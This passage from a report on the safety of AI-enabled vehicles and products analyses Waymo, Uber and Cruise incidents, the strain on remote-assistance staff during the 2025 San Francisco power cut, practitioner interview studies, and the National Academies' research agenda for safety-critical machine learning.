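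Remote staff are supposed to compensate for the model's uncertainty, but they also make errors. Suppose a fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses a week, the software refers one in 100 of these encounters to remote staff, and the staff wrongly clear the car to proceed in one in 100 of those referrals. A car would then illegally pass a bus about once every two weeks, even if the software never made a mistake by itself.

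Events like this could also explain why violations continued after a correction that worked as intended. NHTSA's current investigation of the correction covers 2,895 cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will have to separate violations that the software caused from those that began with a wrong answer. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports.

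Waymo also says that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers do. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. Waymo had received at least two dozen, but it had far fewer cars on the road, so the totals don't show whether its cars do better.

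### The San Francisco power cut, 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

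Small increases in demand can cause long waits once staff have no spare capacity. Suppose staff can answer 60 requests a minute. Few cars wait long when 50 requests arrive each minute, but at 70 the queue grows by 10 a minute, so after an hour a new request has 600 ahead of it and waits ten minutes. Staffing that is adequate when cars need help independently can fail when a common cause affects hundreds of them at once.

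Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo says that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that over 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes the effects on other people. A stalled car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

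These filings come from two parties with opposing interests, so they are weaker evidence than an independent investigation. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city documented at least four. The city admits that its records can't fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully that day. They would have sent fewer requests if their model had recognised dark traffic lights with more confidence, but a request that gets a quick answer does little harm. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo's remedies fit that view. An alert now warns staff when requests surge, and staff can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need to send fewer requests.

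An earlier warning came on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response. Stalled Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again on 4 July 2026, and the mayor then asked for statewide standards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026).

If the Cruise car had waited for a person to respond, it might not have dragged the woman beneath it, but during the power cut, cars that waited blocked emergency vehicles. A rule that cars must wait therefore works only if the company has enough staff to answer quickly when many cars need help at once.

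### Causes by layer

| Case | Model | Hardware | Integration | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Labels kept changing and were never right | No failure found | Earlier positions discarded; one-second delay; factory brake off | Distracted operator; second operator removed; little supervision |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Poor prediction; lost track of the pedestrian | No failure found, but the car's body blocked the lidar's view | Collision misjudged; car moved before staff could intervene | No emergency call; dragging not disclosed |
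| Waymo, Austin | Uncertain about the bus's signals | None reported | One answer released the car | Agent gave the wrong answer |
| Waymo, power cut | Asked for help at some dark lights | None reported in the cars | Cars waited in traffic for an answer | Too few staff for the surge; late suspension of service |

Some of these entries could go in a different column. For example, the Cruise car misjudged the collision partly because its tracking had failed, so that error could also count as a model failure.

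In both the Uber and Cruise cases, a better model could have prevented serious harm, but so could several changes elsewhere. Engineers therefore can't assign each cause a percentage of the accident. If either an attentive operator or a working factory brake would have saved the woman in Tempe, neither failure accounts for half of her death. Engineers can instead compare remedies by their cost and by how many other accidents they would prevent. For instance, keeping an object's earlier positions when its label changes helps with every object that is hard for the model to classify.

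The hardware column lists no broken parts, but it covers only four road-vehicle cases from three companies, which is too little evidence to conclude that broken parts rarely cause accidents. Ford's brake-booster recalls show that such faults do occur in vehicles on the road.

### Severity, hindsight and near misses

Investigations can reveal combinations of causes that crash counts don't show. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents with its test cars in self-driving mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's car. Anyone looking only at those totals would have blamed mainly other drivers. Uber's test cars had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The danger became clear only when investigators put the software's changing labels for the pedestrian, the braking delay, the disabled emergency brake and the operator's phone use on the same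 timeline.

Agencies mostly choose cases in which somebody died or could have, so their investigations don't show how often the same behaviour ends harmlessly. About 23 minutes before the crash, the Uber operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and nothing happened. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the preceding year, mostly after somebody reported them. An investigation of one death can't establish how often looking away like this leads to a crash.

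Investigators can sometimes estimate how common a problem is from one case and data on how much the product is used. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation of Waymo in October 2025, it had examined a single incident in detail. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened before. School districts later reported 23 incidents in Austin and nine in Atlanta (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

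Hindsight affects which causes investigators name. Koopman argues that a pedestrian who had stopped in a lane of moving traffic should have been a warning sign for the Cruise car before the collision. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking her through such a collision an "insane hypothetical". The sign looks obvious to anyone who knows the outcome. To decide whether cars should respond to it, engineers also need to know how often pedestrians pause like this and walk on unharmed. If only one pause in 100,000 leads to a collision, a car that brakes hard every time will do so needlessly in the other 99,999 cases, and each stop risks a collision from behind. Easing off the accelerator carries much less risk and might still be worthwhile.

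The same problem affects judgements about Uber's one-second delay. The delay was meant to prevent dangerous braking for false alarms, and Uber reports that false alarms did not increase after it removed the delay. But by then its cars were driving at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash, so the original worry may have been justified.

Investigators rarely examine accidents that a product prevents. On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB investigators, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked and hit the child, who reported minor injuries. Waymo says the car had slowed to under 6 mph and that, based on Waymo's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. At 6 mph, a car braking hard needs about another half a metre to stop. With that much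 more room, the car would not have touched the child, and there would probably be no public record that the braking had worked.

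## Interviews, surveys and expert reviews of engineering practice

When Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators found that the company had no safety division. Their investigation could not show whether other companies that build AI-enabled products are better organised, so researchers interview or survey the people who work there.

Most of these studies are small, so they are better at finding the obstacles engineers face than at measuring how common those obstacles are. If one practitioner in ten has met a particular obstacle, there is an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9^20) that at least one of 20 interviewees has met it, but 20 interviews are too few to estimate accurately how often it occurs. People who volunteer for a study can also differ from those who don't. Suppose 30 percent of companies use hazard analysis, and 20 percent of those answer a survey about it, compared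 with 5 percent of the rest. Then 63 percent of the answers will come from companies that use hazard analysis, however many questionnaires the researchers send out.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. In interviews for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), software developers who were asked about "AI safety" talked about concrete technical failures. A survey that counted companies working on "AI safety" might therefore count a lot of ordinary debugging. Some respondents to a public questionnaire may also know little about the subject. The second round of *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) added four questions to check respondents' attention and relevant experience.

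### Security surveys, 2020 to 2022

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on their models. The Microsoft team spoke to the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security at each organisation, sometimes the same person. Three government bodies gave no usable answer about their defences. Of the other 25 organisations, 22 said they lacked the right tools. The sample was not random, and even a random sample with that result would only put the true share between 70 and 96 percent. Ten of the 28 organisations worked in cybersecurity and probably knew more about attacks than most, so industry as a whole may have been even less prepared.

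Only six of the organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues questioned were ready to assign staff to the problem of attacks on machine-learning systems. One security analyst worried mainly about targeted phishing and malware, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". That ranking was defensible, since most published break-ins to robots and car chargers have used ordinary software flaws. But when asked which attack on a machine-learning system would do the most damage, nobody chose flaws in the other software that a model depends on. Microsoft's testers later found such a flaw in a video application. Nobody chose physical objects altered to fool a model either, perhaps because none of the organisations made anything like a car or a drone.

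*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) summarises several later studies, including one in which 83 practitioners had low awareness of security in general and of attacks on models in particular. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) appears to describe the same study, but gives the number of practitioners as 72 and attributes their low awareness to companies putting functionality before security. The 2022 paper's own survey concluded that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than ordinary security incidents. This may be true, but companies may also have failed to report some attacks because they did not notice them. Siva Kumar's team had found that security engineers mostly could not detect attacks on models.

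### Technology companies and hazard analysis

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked whether two safety-engineering methods, FMEA and STPA, would suit companies that build machine-learning systems. Between June and August 2022, they interviewed 30 people at six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of such systems. Only two of the 30 were engineers. Four of the companies had formal ethics reviews, but participants described no common procedure for finding risks.

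The interviewer explained FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with a new surgical technique. Each explanation took about five minutes, and a ten-minute discussion followed. Participants liked the structure of both methods but doubted that their companies would adopt them. Companies reward product teams for launches, which a risk assessment can delay. One researcher said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of the entire system, which is an early step in STPA.

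None of the participants had expertise in safety engineering. After a five-minute introduction, they could judge whether a method appealed to them but not whether it would find hazards. Some wanted concrete evidence that STPA works before exploring it. Rismani and colleagues cite eight earlier interviews by Martelaro and colleagues, who were more pessimistic and concluded that existing hazard-analysis tools cannot readily support machine learning.

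### Requirements that practitioners cannot write down

More recent interviews come mainly from the car industry. For *RE for AI in Practice* (RE stands for requirements engineering), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people at six companies and four research organisations between September 2024 and February 2025. They asked about the instructions for labelling images for automated driving. The companies already kept these instructions under version control, revised them after feedback, and often used them alongside ISO 26262.

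A quality expert with 18 years of experience said that nobody could write unambiguous labelling instructions, because images themselves are ambiguous. For example, people disagreed about whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Labellers also differed in how they interpreted an instruction to mark only the visible parts of an object.

Such differences can affect the rest of the car. If a parked car hides the lower half of a pedestrian, one labeller may draw a box around the visible half and another around the whole body. If the software estimates distance from the height of the box, a box half as tall makes a pedestrian 20 metres away appear to be 40 metres away. Labellers may not know how the software uses the box. One machine-learning expert told Saeeda and colleagues that labellers sometimes do not understand why they are labelling something.

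Budget pressure makes this worse. A data scientist said that correcting errors caused by a tight labelling budget cost three times as much as labelling properly would have. In another case, a team halved its manual checks and wrong labels got through.

Requirements also go out of date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers, mostly from the Swedish car industry, between March and June 2025. Engineers retrain a model or fit a better sensor, but the documents still describe the old one. Saeeda and Abraham call the backlog of outdated requirements and postponed checks "requirements debt". One machine-learning engineer's main requirement was that any loss of performance be justified by an improvement elsewhere that might matter more. That works only if somebody has decided what matters more.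 Otherwise, a team could accept a detector that finds more cyclists but fewer people in wheelchairs.

Saeeda and Abraham also say that requirements debt increases missed detections and false alarms. Their interviews support the claim that documents fall behind, but not this one, because they did not measure any product's performance.

| Study | Interviews | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
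| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Published in 2020 | 28 organisations | Attacks on models |
| Rismani and colleagues | June to August 2022 | 30 people | Social and ethical risks |
| Saeeda and colleagues | September 2024 to February 2025 | 20 people | Labelling instructions |
| Saeeda and Abraham | March to June 2025 | 16 people | Changing requirements |

The differences between the earlier and later interviews may reflect the choice of industry more than any progress over time. In 2020 and 2022, most participants lacked tools or an established method. By 2025, participants discussed safety standards as part of their work and complained about keeping up with changes. But the earlier studies covered mostly software and services, while the later ones covered the automotive industry, which has had ISO 26262 since 2011, and nobody interviewed the same organisations twice.

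### Suppliers, teams and responsibility after release

Ten of the 28 organisations in the 2020 study used machine learning as an online service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Many security analysts also assumed that the toolkits large companies publish were secure against attacks on models. *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026), an expert review of AI design tools, reports that engineers want to know the amount and variety of data that went into a model, but that this information rarely exists. None of these sources shows how often suppliers refuse to share data or models. Some suppliers may never have recorded the information.

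Responsibility can also be unclear inside a company. One product manager told Rismani's team that it was unclear whether researchers or product managers should check that a test data set was representative. Teams that found a problem sometimes had no authority to fix it. Saeeda and Abraham describe similar problems in the car industry, where repeated misunderstandings between requirements, data and safety teams reduced trust and delayed decisions.

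After release, the people who notice a problem often work for a different organisation from those who can fix it. Participants in the 2022 interviews said they had no rigorous way to find social and ethical harms after launch and relied on users, the media or outside auditors to report them.

For medical devices, the recent evidence comes from expert reviews and legal analysis rather than interviews with the people who build them. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Radiology, explains that EU law requires manufacturers to keep collecting information about a device's performance in use. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* examines an AI product for prostate cancer under two EU laws, the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. Together, the laws divide ten groups of duties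 among four roles: AI provider, AI deployer, manufacturer and healthcare provider. *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices* says that "responsibility lies across all stakeholders", but this gives a hospital little help in deciding who should act. For example, if the software starts to miss tumours after a hospital buys a new scanner, the hospital and the manufacturer may have to work together to find the cause, because the hospital knows about the scanner and the manufacturer knows about the model.

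Comparable interviews with people who build robots or aircraft are hard to find. The manufacturing roadmap notes that aviation regulators require an auditable chain of evidence, and that it is unclear who signs off a design from an opaque AI model.

### The National Academies review

The most thorough expert review is *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, which the National Academies published in 2025 with funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy. George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the committee that wrote it. Ten members completed the work, eight from universities and two from IBM and Microsoft. None worked for a company that mainly makes cars, aircraft or medical devices, although the committee consulted safety professionals and people from industry.

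A National Academies committee concluded that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures. To illustrate the gap, it notes that the best image classifier it cites is right 97 percent of the time on a standard benchmark, while safety-critical systems commonly need an error rate of one in a billion. The classifier's error rate is thirty million times that, and the committee says that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

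As with two detection channels, adding classifiers could close the gap between the two numbers only if the classifiers almost never made the same errors. The comparison is also rough, because the first number counts mislabelled photographs and the second has no stated unit. In aviation, the limit of one in a billion applies to catastrophic failures per flight hour, and one mislabelled image rarely causes an accident.

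*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports on a webinar at which committee member Thomas Dietterich said that machine-learning researchers generally focus on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. Suppose detector A misses 0.1 percent of pedestrians by day and 5 percent at night, while detector B misses 0.5 percent at any time. If 5 percent of the pedestrians in a benchmark appear at night, A misses about 0.35 percent, fewer than B. If half the pedestrians on a route appear at night, A misses 2.55 percent, five times as many as B. The National Academies want benchmarks that divide a task into scenarios, rate the possible harm in each, and evaluate a model over a range of scenario mixtures. B would probably score better than A on such a benchmark.

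This is one of ten research needs the committee identified:

| Area | Research needed |
|---|---|
| Data | Tools for specifying and collecting data; benchmarks for safety-critical tasks |
| Training | Algorithms for changing mixtures of scenarios; ways to prevent or detect reliance on coincidences |
| Explanation and uncertainty | Explanations that scale to large models; general ways to express uncertainty; general ways to calibrate it |
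| Verification | Methods that work for large networks |
| Use in a product | Evaluation of the whole system throughout its life; measures and safeguards for particular tasks |

Eight of the ten needs mainly concern the model or its data, even though the committee calls evaluation of whole systems "largely a green field". Only 16 of the 63 attack studies tested the vehicle's behaviour, which supports that description. The committee also left security and a full treatment of people's role outside its scope. Its agenda is therefore little help with cases like Uber's distracted operator, or the Waymo agent who wrongly cleared a car to pass a school bus. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a February 2025 workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out another research agenda, which covers chatbots as well as physical systems.

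When nobody can write down a requirement in full, the National Academies suggest specifying how much training data the component needs and how that data must vary. Several teams could write these specifications independently, and close agreement would suggest that the specifications are valid. However, teams with similar experience may leave the same people out of their specifications, just as two detectors trained on the same images may fail to detect the same people.

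The committee also wants manufacturers to show that a product is safe enough before it is widely used, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after accidents. The National Academies contrast US aviation regulators, who generally get involved early in development, with NHTSA, which more often gets involved near the end. The committee bases this recommendation on its judgement, not on a comparison of accident rates under the two approaches.

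The committee calls for graduate courses that combine machine learning with safety engineering. One of its members, Jonathan How of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said at the webinar that companies could also train the engineers they already have. A product manager in the 2022 interviews thought that adopting FMEA or STPA would mean hiring "an entirely new type of person".
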